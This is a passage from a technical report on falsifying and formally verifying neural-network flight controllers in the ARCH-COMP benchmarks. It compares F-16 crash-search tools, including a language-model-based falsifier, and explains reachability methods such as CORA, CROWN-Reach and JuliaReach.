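| ATheNA (hand-written score) | 10 of 10; mean 388.5, median 375.5 | 10 of 10; mean 388.5, median 375.5 |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimisation) | 10 of 10; mean 123.0, median 125 | 10 of 10; mean 123.0, median 125 |
| FReaK (Koopman surrogate) | 10 of 10; mean 1.0, median 1 | did not take part |
| Part-X (probabilistic estimate) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

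Random sampling also estimates how much of the box leads to a crash. Ten crashes in about 1,470 independent simulations suggest a share of roughly 0.7%, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.3% to 1.2%. Even at the low end of that range, a random search with 1,500 simulations would miss every crash less than 1% of the time.

If the starting states that lead to a crash fill a triangle in the steep, heavily banked corner of the box, that triangle extends only about one degree in pitch and two degrees in roll. The triangular shape is a guess, but the estimate suggests that only a small part of the box is dangerous.

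By this measure, most of the search tools gain little from their sophistication. ATheNA needs more than twice as many simulations as random sampling, although its hand-written score directs the search towards the corner that should be most dangerous. Khandait and colleagues do not explain this. Simulated annealing may be slow to reach such a small target because it moves in steps and sometimes goes backwards.

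ConBO-LS needed 123 simulations on average, only slightly fewer than random sampling's 147, but it always runs 100 before the guided phase starts. If the 123 includes those, the guided phase needed only about 23 more on average. Random sampling that has failed 100 times still needs another 147 on average, because each sample is independent of the earlier ones.

Comparing the two years requires more caution. ARIsTEO's mean fell from 172 to 46, though both reports describe the same settings for it. Counts from ten attempts vary a lot, but this gap seems too large to be luck. The ATheNA figures are identical in both years, so the team probably reused them. Khandait and colleagues state that they reused the Ψ-TaLiRo results, including ConBO-LS and Part-X, because no new ones arrived and the benchmark had not changed. ARIsTEO and the random baseline therefore seem to be the only entries in the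 table with new F-16 results in 2026.

### Why a language model needs only one try

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort, found a crash on its first simulation in all ten runs. The smaller gpt-5-nano also found a crash in all ten runs, after 3.2 simulations on average, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b found one in nine runs, after 12.4 on average. The researchers capped each run at 100 simulations to save money, while the competition allows 1,500.

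LLM-Falsifier prompts a language model to propose one start at a time. The full prompt names the inputs and states the requirement, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue lets the model reason about cause and effect before it has any data. After each simulation, the software adds ρ, some values from the flight, and the time of lowest altitude. On a car problem, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning trace includes the conclusion that full throttle and no braking will exceed a speed limit, and its first proposal uses those inputs.

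The F-16 results support this explanation less well. In a separate test, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the names and the requirement and gave gpt-5-nano only numbered inputs, their ranges and the values of ρ. It still found a crash in every run, after 3.3 simulations on average. With the names and the requirement restored, the average was 4.1. Adding flight data lowered it to 1.9, and also adding the moment of lowest altitude raised it to 3.2. With ten runs per setting, these differences may well be noise.

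A simpler explanation is that the dangerous starts lie at an extreme of the ranges. The box has eight corners. If a crash occurs where the dive is steepest and the bank is largest, two of the corners produce one, since yaw does not matter. A script that tried the corners in random order would then need three simulations on average, close to gpt-5-nano's 3.3, and it would need no description of the problem. The competition has no corner-testing baseline, and the F-16 results suggest that it would be a better baseline than random sampling for problems with few inputs.

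Simulation counts also leave out the time spent generating proposals. On the car problem, gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per proposal and gpt-oss-20b about four. If an F-16 simulation takes half a second, 147 random runs would finish in about 74 seconds, before gpt-5-mini made its first proposal. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend their method mainly for models that are slow to simulate, which the F-16 model probably is not.

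FReaK's mean of 1.0 simulations also presumably leaves out its initial random simulation, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note it needs before it has a surrogate. Only about 0.7% of starts lead to a crash, so that random run is very unlikely to have found one in all ten attempts.

The LLM-Falsifier paper also lists random sampling as finding no crash on the F-16. It takes its baselines from the 2025 competition report, which states that nobody ran random sampling on this problem in that version of the competition. In the 2026 results, random sampling found a crash ten times out of ten, so LLM-Falsifier's lead over it is smaller than the paper's table suggests.

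### Nobody has independently checked the crashes

Since 2021 the organisers have replayed the runs that participants submit. Their validation software checks that the inputs lie within the allowed ranges, that the run breaks the requirement, and that the reported ρ agrees with the verdict. The software does not support the F-16 model. In their 2025 report, Khandait and colleagues said they planned to add it, and in 2026 they listed it again among the remaining tasks.

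Each crash in the table is therefore known only from the report of the team that found it. There is no particular reason to doubt these reports, and several unrelated methods have found crashes. But replays have exposed problems in other benchmarks. In the engine-control problem, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found violations with a throttle just under that limit, but the export file rounded the values up to 61.2, and the validation software rejected them as invalid. A similar rounding error could matter in the F-16 problem if an initial state that leads to a crash lies very close to a safe one.

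The teams may not be running the same aircraft model, because it exists in both MATLAB and Python versions. ARIsTEO and ATheNA are MATLAB toolboxes, Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python one, and participants run the experiments on their own machines. A claimed F-16 crash would be easy to check, because it consists of three angles and a 15-second simulation. The published tables leave out how far below zero each crashing run went, so it is unclear whether the aircraft misses a recovery by inches or by hundreds of feet.

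The starting ranges are the same in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether earlier editions used them. Simulation counts from before and after 2022 are also not quite comparable, because Ernst, Arcaini, Fainekos and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, changed the experimental settings to make the tools easier to compare.

### What an empty search supports

Suppose that a different F-16 controller completed 1,500 independent random runs without a crash. An engineer could then say with 95% confidence that p, the probability of a crash from a random start, is at most about 0.2%. If p were larger, the chance of seeing no crash, (1 − p)^1500, would be less than 5%. For n runs without a crash, the bound is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to one in a million would take about three million runs.

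This bound depends on three conditions:

- The runs must be independent, and the engineer must fix their number in advance.
- The starts must come from one fixed distribution, such as uniform sampling over the box.
- The probability p refers to that distribution and no other.

The crash probability depends on how the starting states are distributed. In the competition's problem, about 0.7% of the box of starting states leads to a crash. Suppose all of those states lie within a corner that makes up 1% of the box. A uniform distribution over the whole box gives a crash probability of 0.7%, but if real emergencies always began at random points in that corner, the probability would be about 70% with the same aircraft and controller. Nobody has published evidence that uniformly distributed angles resemble the dives that unconscious pilots get into.

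Finding no violation in many random simulations can be misleading, as a car problem from the same category shows. The car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations, which bounds the probability that a random simulation violates the limit at about 0.02%. Full throttle with no braking does exceed the limit slightly, reaching 120.2 in the run that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues plot. A driver could easily do this, but random sampling almost never does, because it draws each throttle and brake setting separately and would have to draw a high throttle and a low brake several times in a row.

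The bound does not apply to a search that uses ρ, because the optimiser's runs depend on one another and concentrate where earlier results suggest a crash is likely. If those results are misleading, the optimiser may use most of its 1,500 simulations around a harmless dip in ρ and never reach the dangerous region. If such a search finds no crash, the result may reassure an engineer who knows the tool and the problem well, but it has no confidence level.

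Searches often fail to find a violation even when one exists. Koll and colleagues ran simulated annealing on an F-16 model and three other systems, using requirements they had picked so that 55% to 90% of searches would find a violation. The other 10% to 45% therefore missed violations that exist. Similarly, in one run by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues on the competition's F-16 problem, gpt-oss-20b used all 100 of its simulations without finding a crash.

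### Part-X and the crash share of zero

Part-X, another method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates the share of the starting box that violates the requirement, even if the search finds no violation, and gives lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence. In the competition, it simulates 20 starts and fits a Gaussian process to ρ. It classifies a region as safe if the Gaussian process predicts with enough confidence that ρ is positive throughout, and as violating if it predicts that ρ is negative throughout. It cuts any undecided region in two and samples each half further, until it reaches 2,000 simulations. It then estimates the violating share by drawing random points from its fitted models.

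For the F-16, Part-X found no crash in ten attempts, and both its bounds are zero, which would mean that essentially none of the box leads to a crash. Random sampling put the figure at about 0.7% of the box, and ConBO-LS, from the same toolbox, found a crash every time. These results cannot all be right if the tools analysed the same problem. Part-X may have used a different version of the model or a different starting altitude, or its Gaussian process may have predicted that a small dangerous corner was safe because of a few safe samples nearby. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the Part-X results in depth, and they report the same figures in both years.

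The rest of the Part-X table favours the second explanation somewhat. In a problem with five cars that must keep their distance, Part-X found violations in nine of ten attempts, yet both of its bounds are zero. An upper bound of zero cannot be exactly right when the same tool has found violations. The violating region may be too small for the random points to hit, but a crash share of 0.7% should show up.

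The 95% attached to these bounds also means something different from the 95% in the 0.2% calculation. The simple bound would hold for any model, however irregular its behavior, while Part-X's bounds depend on how well a Gaussian process predicts ρ between the points Part-X has tested. In return, Part-X can concentrate its simulations near the boundary between safe and violating starts and roughly map it, which is closer to what an engineer wants than a single probability. On the evidence so far, its F-16 map is unreliable.

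### Could a tool prove that there is no crash?

No tool can prove the competition's requirement for the whole starting box, because the aircraft crashes from some starts. A proof would have to exclude the corner of the box that contains them. Because a tool over-approximates the states the aircraft can reach, it would probably also fail to decide a strip of starts next to that corner, where the aircraft recovers with little height to spare. The width of that strip would be a fair measure of how good the tool is.

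It is unclear whether anyone has published a proof that rules out a crash in the full 16-variable model. Among the competition's falsification tools, FReaK comes closest, because it computes reachable sets for a linear surrogate of the model, but it uses them only to suggest the next simulation. Even if those sets stayed above the ground, the F-16 model could still crash, because FReaK does not bound the difference between the surrogate and the model.

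A proof that the F-16 model avoids a crash would fit most naturally in ARCH-COMP's category for nonlinear systems. The 2026 report on that category, by Geretti and colleagues, describes six tools applied to seven problems, two of which involve some switching between modes. It is unclear whether the category has ever included the F-16.

One alternative to computing reachable sets is a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

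1. B is zero or negative at every allowed start.
2. B is positive in every state with the aircraft at or below the ground.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, it decreases along the aircraft's motion.

Together these conditions rule out a crash. For the aircraft to reach the ground, B would have to rise from zero or below to a positive value, which the third condition prevents. The argument requires no simulation and has no time limit, so it would cover the aircraft's whole flight under the recovery logic, not only the first 15 seconds.

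Finding such a function for the F-16 would be difficult. Heading and the two horizontal positions do not affect the altitude, which leaves 13 of the 16 variables. A general polynomial of degree four in 13 variables has 2,380 coefficients, and the tool would have to choose them so that the third condition holds over an entire surface in 13-dimensional space. Standard methods for finding polynomial certificates also require the model's equations to be polynomial. The wind tunnel tables are not, and even the version with smoothed tables includes an engine model with breaks. Each flight mode in the recovery logic may also need its own function, and the functions must agree whenever the logic switches modes.

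A statistical reachable set is a weaker result that takes much less computation. An engineer runs many random simulations, draws a region around the states they reach, and calculates the probability that a new run would fall outside it. For example, after 1,500 independent runs, the chance that the next random run goes to a lower altitude than all of them is at most 1 in 1,501, averaged over all the batches the engineer might have drawn.

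The same reasoning extends to the whole state. The smallest box around the 1,500 simulated states at a chosen moment has one range for each of the 16 variables. A new state falls outside the box only if it sets a new minimum or maximum in at least one variable. There are 32 such minimums and maximums, so the probability is at most 32/1,501, or about 2%. The result holds for any aircraft, whether or not its dynamics are smooth, and the number of simulations needed does not depend on how complicated the equations are.

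A 2% chance of error is too large to be reassuring, though, when the crash affects less than 1% of starts. More runs would reduce that chance, but it would still be a probability under the chosen sampling distribution, with the same limits as the clean-record bound. It is unclear whether anyone has published a statistical reachable set for the competition's version of the F-16 problem.

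## How does a tool prove that a neural controller keeps an aircraft safe?

A tool proves that a neural controller keeps an aircraft safe by tracking all possible flights at once. It starts from a set of initial states, computes a set containing every state the aircraft could be in one control period later, and repeats this until the end of the flight. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, no flight from the initial set can reach one. The computed sets also include states the aircraft cannot reach, and most of the work goes into keeping this excess from growing.

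### One control period

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the loop that CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, runs for each control period:

1. Take the set of states the aircraft could be in when the controller takes its reading.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give for those states.
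3. Combine the two sets, so that each element is a state together with a command.
4. Move the combined set forward by one sampling period, holding each command constant.
5. Discard the commands, keep the states, and go back to step 1.

To hold a command in step 4, the tool treats it as an extra state variable that never changes, u′ = 0. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and its network gives three commands, so the tool tracks a set over fifteen variables. Step 4 produces one set containing the states at the end of the period, which starts the next round, and another containing the states at every moment during the period. The second set is needed because an aircraft could dip below a limit and recover between two readings.

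The tool has to over-approximate at each stage. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) note in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that whether a neural-network control loop can reach a given state is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

### Bounding the network's output

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common one, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as y keeps the same sign over the whole set, ReLU is a straight line and the tool can handle it exactly. If y can have either sign, the tool must consider both cases, and the number of cases can double with each such neuron. The Airplane controller that Kochdumper and colleagues analysed has three hidden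 layers of 100 ReLU neurons, so an exact calculation could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 10⁹⁰.

Tools therefore replace the curve with something simpler and add a band that covers the error. Suppose y lies between −1 and 1. The straight line 0.5y + 0.25 is at most 0.25 above or below ReLU(y). The parabola 0.25(y + 1)² is at most 0.25 above it and never below it, so its error band is half as wide. CORA can use either, and Kochdumper and colleagues found that for ReLU the parabola from this formula usually gives a tighter result than one fitted to sample points.

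The quadrotor and attitude controllers use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. CORA fits a parabola to ten points on the sigmoid, then measures the gap between the two curves at closely spaced points. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25 and the slope of the parabola is easy to bound, so the gap can change only by a known amount between neighbouring points. CORA spaces the points so that this amount is at most 0.001, and widens the error band around the parabola to allow for it, so the band also holds between the samples.

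### Moving the plant forward with a guaranteed error

Unlike a simulation, a proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error of each small step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a standard way to get one, in which the tool guesses an error band and then checks the guess.

Suppose a drone drifts sideways at a speed v between 1 and 2 m/s while drag slows it down according to v′ = −v. From a starting speed v₀, a first estimate of the speed after t seconds is the straight line v₀ − v₀t. The tool must find a band around this line that is certain to contain the true speed for the first 0.1 seconds.

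The tool might first guess that the error is between −0.005 and 0.005 m/s. It substitutes the line plus any error in that band into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates. The resulting curve has an error between −0.0005 and 0.0105 relative to the line, which is partly outside the band, so the tool tries a wider one. A guess of −0.02 to 0.02 gives an error between −0.002 and 0.012, entirely inside the guess. This proves that the true curve stays within the band, because repeating the substitution (Picard iteration) converges to the true curve, and a curve that starts in the band remains in it after every repetition. Substituting the narrower band of −0.002 to 0.012 tightens the bound to −0.0012 to 0.0102. The true error is between 0 and 0.0097.

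A *Taylor model* is a polynomial with an error interval attached. Here the polynomial is the line v₀ − v₀t. Real tools use more terms and several variables, and they round outwards so that the computer's rounding errors can't break the guarantee.

### Checking the requirement

Schilling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of requirement. If the aircraft must avoid some states, the tool checks that no computed set overlaps them. If the aircraft must reach a goal at a given time, the tool checks that the set computed for that time lies entirely inside the goal. The quadrotor's goal is a band of altitudes only 0.12 wide, so a wider computed set fails the check even if every real flight ends in the middle of the band.

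### How a lost dependency ruins the result

Steps 2 and 3 of the loop can go wrong if the tool combines the set of states with the set of commands without keeping track of how the network's command depends on the state.

Suppose a drone hovers x metres above its target height, with x between 1 and 2. Ten times a second, the controller reads x and commands a vertical speed u = −x, so the drone descends faster when it is further away. The height changes by 0.1u in each period:

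next x = x + 0.1u.

Since u = −x, the next x is 0.9x, so the true range shrinks by 10% every period. Now suppose the tool computes that u lies between −2 and −1 but does not record which command belongs to which height. To find the upper end of the next range, it pairs the highest drone, at 2 metres, with the gentlest descent, −1, which only a drone at 1 metre would receive. The upper end comes out as 1.9 instead of 1.8. The lower end comes out as 0.8 instead of 0.9, because the tool pairs the lowest drone with the fastest descent.

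| Periods | Range if the tool loses the dependency | Width | True range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.61 to 1.82 | 1.21 | 0.81 to 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | −58.7 to 58.7 | 117.4 | 0.0052 to 0.0103 | 0.0052 |

The careless range grows by 10% every period. After 50 periods, or five seconds, it is 117 metres wide, while the true range is about 5 millimetres wide. If the requirement were that the drone must never sink below its target, the tool would have to return "unknown" after 0.6 seconds, when its range first includes heights below the target.

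The error comes entirely from how the tool keeps track of the state and the control input. The tool represented the network exactly (u = −x) and solved the plant's equation exactly, so better bounds on either would not have helped.

The tool can fix this by representing the uncertainty as a variable. The starting height becomes x = 1.5 + 0.5α, where α is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The command is then u = −1.5 − 0.5α, with the same α, and the next height is 1.35 + 0.45α, which gives the exact range of 0.9 to 1.8.

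### Ways to describe a set

The same kind of loss can happen between two state variables. Suppose the possible states form a square and the motion turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool redraws such a box after every eighth of a turn, then after one full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the real set, which has only rotated. Schilling and colleagues call the build-up of such errors the wrapping effect.

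Each tool's answer to both problems depends on the kind of set that it uses.

| Set | What it is | Where the tools use it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval box | A separate range for each variable, with no links between them | immrax, first method |
| Zonotope | A centre plus several arrows, each multiplied by its own unknown factor between −1 and 1; always convex and symmetrical | JuliaReach, for the network |
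| Polynomial zonotope | A zonotope whose factors may also be multiplied together or raised to powers, so the set can bend | CORA, for network and plant |
| Taylor model | A polynomial plus an error interval | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for the plant |
| Star set | A centre plus arrows, with factors that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities | NNV, until 2025 |
| Polytope | All points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities; a shape with flat faces | immrax, second method |

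Replacing the formula with a small network makes the drone example more realistic. The network u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) has two neurons and computes exactly −x. While the drone is between 1 and 2 metres above its target, neither neuron's input changes sign, so the tool has nothing to approximate. But if the drone can start anywhere from 1 metre below the target to 1 metre above it, both inputs can be positive or negative. For different approximations, the next table shows the command in the first period and the resulting bound on the drone's distance from the target after 50 periods.

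| How the tool describes the command | Command | Bound on distance after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | anything from −1 to 1 | 117 m |
| A straight line for each neuron | −x, off by up to 0.5 | 0.077 m |
| A parabola for each neuron | −x, off by up to 0.25 | 0.020 m |
| The best pair of straight lines for the whole network | −1.5x, off by up to 0.5 | 0.0052 m |
| Exact | −x | 0.0052 m |

Every method that links the command to x gives a shrinking range, even with a fairly crude approximation of the network. The example is too small to rank the tools, since real controllers have up to a thousand neurons and several inputs.

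### CORA

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. These sets can be curved, such as the arc of points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1. Any convex set that contains this arc must also contain the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. A network's outputs often form bent shapes like this.

Kochdumper and colleagues distinguish dependent factors, like the α in the drone example, which can appear in several places, from independent factors, which each appear in only one. CORA uses independent factors for the error bands. The dependent factors stay the same as a set passes through the network, so the set of commands shares them with the set of states, and CORA matches them up when it combines the two sets. CORA also replaces the plant's equations with polynomials and an error term, which suits the method because a polynomial function turns one polynomial zonotope into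 another.

The description grows with each layer because every parabola multiplies factors together. To limit this growth, CORA regularly merges the least important terms into a plain box, which loses the links those terms carried.

Kochdumper and colleagues report that their method was significantly faster than the other tools on all but two of their closed-loop benchmarks. They took the other tools' times from published papers, in which each tool's developers had chosen the settings. This makes the comparison fair to each tool in its settings, but the computers may have differed. Their method failed to verify a benchmark with only two state variables, which another tool, POLAR, verified in three seconds.

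### CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach joins two existing programs, one for each half of the loop. The program for the network uses CROWN, a method that finds one linear function that is always below the network's output and another always above it. It works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds until only the network's inputs remain. Shen and Chou explain that working backwards often gives much tighter bounds, because the choice of bounds for each neuron takes the later layers into account. A refinement called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines. In the drone example, the best slopes give a command of −1.5x, off by up to 0.5. This is better than −x with the same error because at x = 1, the true command is −1 and the bounds allow −2 to −1, so any error pushes the drone harder towards its target. The resulting bound on the drone's distance is exact.

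For the plant, the tool uses Flow*, a library that moves Taylor models forward in time. CROWN's bounds are linear functions of the state, and the Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting conditions. The tool substitutes the Taylor model into the bounds to get the command as a polynomial in the starting conditions, plus an error interval. This keeps the dependency much as the shared α did.

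The CROWN-Reach team has not yet published a paper on its algorithm, so outsiders know the method from short descriptions and the public code. Sasaki and colleagues say a paper is in preparation. Shen and Chou describe a related tool, DiffReach, in more detail. It combines CROWN with Taylor models that have only linear terms and a few simple products with time, so their size grows with the square of the number of state variables rather than the cube. Shen and Chou designed DiffReach to be fast enough to run while a robot is planning its movements. It was not part of the 2026 competition.

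For a plant that moves in discrete steps, a tool can keep the dependency more directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and the network as one function from the current state to the next, and bounds that function as a whole. For the drone, the function is x + 0.1N(x), and the bounds account for how the command depends on x. A plant with differential equations first needs something like a Taylor model, because no simple formula gives its next state.

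### JuliaReach

JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it sends zonotopes through the network. A zonotope has flat sides and cannot represent curves exactly, so each conversion loses some precision. Schilling and colleagues limit the loss by converting the linear and nonlinear terms of the Taylor model separately. In one of their examples, the Taylor model contains the polynomial 0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The linear terms go into the zonotope unchanged. The nonlinear term 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, so they replace it with 0.3 plus or minus 0.3. The result is 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b, plus or minus 0.3.

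After the network runs, JuliaReach converts only the commands back to a Taylor model. It joins them to the Taylor model it had for the state before the conversion, which still contains the nonlinear terms. This preserves the relationships among the state variables from one period to the next.

The link between the state and the new command is weaker. Kochdumper and colleagues write that JuliaReach loses dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because one of them, Schilling, helped develop JuliaReach.

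### immrax

immrax describes the whole reachable set with a single run of a larger system, called an embedding system. In its first method the set is an interval box, and the larger system has two variables for each state variable, for the lower and the upper edge of the range. A twelve-variable aircraft becomes a 24-variable system, which takes very little time to simulate.

In the drone example, let x range from L to H. The lower edge only has to move as fast as the fastest descent among drones at that edge. Those drones all have x = L and receive the command −L, so L′ = −L. Similarly, H′ = −H, so the range shrinks. If the tool bounded the network over the whole range first, it would use −H for the lower edge and −L for the upper, and after five seconds the range would be 148 times its starting width. To keep the link between the command and x, immrax gets linear bounds on the network from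 CROWN and substitutes them into the plant's equations before it computes how the edges move.

A box that preserves this link can still suffer from the wrapping effect. The second method in immrax uses polytopes with moving faces. It computes how small deviations from one central flight would turn and stretch, and turns the faces in the same way. The polytope then rotates with the real set, so no larger box is needed.

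Shen and Chou say that immrax relies on "conservative interval propagation". This describes its first method better than its second, which Sasaki and colleagues report it used for most of the problems it attempted in 2026.

### Two tools that have left

NNV took part until 2025 and used star sets. These suit ReLU networks because the tightest convex shape around the ReLU curve is a triangle, which three linear inequalities describe exactly. NNV can also split the set at each neuron whose input changes sign within the set, which gives an exact answer for the network as long as there are few such neurons.

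However, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that NNV uses CORA to analyse the plant. Schilling and colleagues argue that switching between kinds of set loses the dependencies. For the small drone network, star sets would give the exact range of commands, −1 to 1, but if the plant analysis used only that range, the result after five seconds would still be 117 metres.

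GoTube, which took part in 2024, solves a series of optimisation problems to build a tube around the flights that start in a ball of initial states. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, it does not carry errors over from one time step to the next, so it avoids the growing excess. But the tube contains the flights only with a chosen level of confidence, so a "verified" result from GoTube is a weaker guarantee than one from the other tools.

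### Splitting

If the computed sets are still too large, the tool can cut the initial set into pieces and analyse each one. If every piece passes, so does the whole set. Smaller pieces narrow the error bands and stop some neurons from changing sign. In the drone example, cutting the range at zero leaves each neuron with one sign in each half, so the approximation becomes exact.

Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces is a poor substitute for keeping the dependency. If the method ignores the dependency, each piece grows 117-fold in 50 periods, whatever its width. To prove that the drone starting between 1 and 2 metres never sinks below its target, the tool would need about 11,400 equal pieces, even though the problem has only one variable.

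As in the F-16 cases, splitting each of d uncertain quantities into k parts gives kᵈ pieces. The quadrotor starts with six uncertain quantities, so splitting each into eight parts gives 262,144 pieces. At one second per piece, checking them all would take three days on one processor core. The pieces do not depend on each other, so a computer with 64 cores could finish in a little over an hour, but two more uncertain quantities would multiply the time by 64.

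Developers therefore cut only where it helps. For the quadrotor, the CROWN-Reach team cut four of the six quantities, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. A tool can also start with large pieces and cut again only those that fail. CROWN-Reach can do this, and CORA needed to do it for one of the two networks in a robot navigation problem.

Choosing which quantity to cut is a separate problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) makes this choice using the symbols that a computed set keeps from the initial set. When a computed set is too large, the tool can use these symbols to identify which starting quantity contributes most to its width.

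The way a network is trained also affects how much work it takes to verify. The robot navigation problem has two networks with the same layout, and the developers trained one of them on whole sets of states to make it robust. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces to verify the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one. Changing the training may therefore save a developer more time than improving the tool.

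### From a bad run to a rigorous counterexample

Splitting the set of starting states does not help if a run from one of them violates the requirement. CORA first simulates random runs to look for such states, then checks that any violation it finds is not a simulation error.

Suppose the drifting drone starts at exactly 2 m/s and must stay above 1.805 m/s for 0.1 seconds. A crude one-step simulation gives 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 m/s, which violates the requirement. With the error band from before, the tool can prove that the true speed after 0.1 seconds lies between 1.8089 and 1.8102 m/s, so the drone meets the requirement and the simulated violation is false. If the limit were 1.82 m/s, the whole interval would be below it, which would be a rigorous counterexample.

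To check a possible counterexample for the full closed loop, the tool runs the same algorithm as for a proof, but starts from a single state instead of the whole initial set. The computed set begins as a point and stays thin, because the only uncertainty comes from the tool's own error bands. The tool confirms the counterexample if this set lies completely inside the unsafe states at some moment, whereas a proof requires that the computed set never touch them.

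The JuliaReach team picks the starting state by hand. For the Airplane benchmark, it took the highest value of every starting variable, and the run broke a limit within seven control periods, so the set enclosing the run had little time to grow. Sasaki and colleagues describe this kind of enclosure for CORA and JuliaReach. They also mention a sampling-based falsifier for CROWN-Reach but do not say whether it encloses the runs it finds.

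### Continuous feedback is a different system

All of this assumes sample-and-hold. immrax supports only continuous feedback, so it analyses a different closed loop.

With sample-and-hold, the drone's starting height of 1 to 2 metres shrinks by 10% each period and ends between 0.0052 and 0.0103 metres after five seconds. With continuous feedback, x′ = −x, and the height ends between 0.0067 and 0.0135 metres. Only the sampled drone would meet a requirement to be within 0.012 metres of the target by then. It descends slightly faster because each command depends on the height at the start of the period, when the drone was further away.

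Sampling can also make a stable controller unstable. If the controller read the height only every 2.5 seconds, each period would multiply x by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the drone would swing further past its target each time. With continuous feedback it would settle smoothly. A proof for the continuous version therefore does not carry over to the sampled one without an extra argument that bounds the effect of the delay.

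The single pendulum, on which immrax's result differs from those of the other tools, has to reach a range of angles within half a second. In Sasaki and colleagues' results, the continuous run that fails starts from the upper corner of the initial set and reaches the range too late. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed differing results on Attitude Control in 2025 to the same difference between continuous and sampled control. Flight computers take readings at intervals, so the sampled version is closer to a real aircraft.

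### Proofs without a time limit

Reachable-set proofs cover only the period up to a chosen time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a guarantee for a few seconds is often not enough for a system that should stay safe however long the trip lasts.

An alternative method avoids computing reachable sets. A person first uses a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching to prove that any controller obeying certain rules keeps the aircraft safe forever. A program then checks that the network obeys those rules in every relevant state. Because the program analyzes only the network, not its repeated interaction with the aircraft, errors do not accumulate.

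The invented aircraft from the beginning loses at most 132 metres of height if its network always commands at least 1.5 m/s² upward during a descent. If the network also never commands a downward acceleration, the aircraft never descends again once that descent ends. So if a program can prove that the network follows both rules, an aircraft that starts at 140 metres never reaches the ground.

Suitable rules are hard to find. Teuber and colleagues use rules that control theorists have already worked out, for example for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The method also gives no proof for a network that breaks a rule in some state, even if the network is safe. It proves safety for unlimited time in some of the VerticalCAS scenarios.

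## What was proved about the collision-avoidance, airplane and attitude controllers?

The 2026 tools proved or falsified nearly every case in these three problems. For VerticalCAS, they proved three of the eight cases and found violations in the other five. No network could have passed four of those five, because the benchmark starts the aircraft too close together. All three tools that attempted the Airplane problem found a violation, and three tools proved that the attitude controller meets its requirement.

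### VerticalCAS: nine networks and ten seconds

VerticalCAS involves two aircraft. The *ownship* carries the collision-avoidance system, and the *intruder* flies level towards it. Three numbers describe the encounter:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet (negative if the intruder is below);
- the ownship's climb rate;
- τ, the number of seconds until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally.

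A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Once a second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories. The pilot has some choice in how to respond, so the benchmark lists the accelerations each advisory permits, as fractions of g, the acceleration of gravity.

| Advisory | Permitted vertical accelerations |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
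| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 or more | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 or more | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or to 2,500 | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or to 2,500 | g/3 |

A pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory holds the current climb rate.

The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. A network takes the three numbers as input and gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the highest score. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) first wrote the encounter as a decision problem with penalties for near collisions at τ = 0, for alerting the pilot at all, and for reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory. They solved it on a grid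 of states to get a large table of scores. They then trained the networks to reproduce the table, using a training error that penalizes a mistake more if it could change which advisory scores highest.

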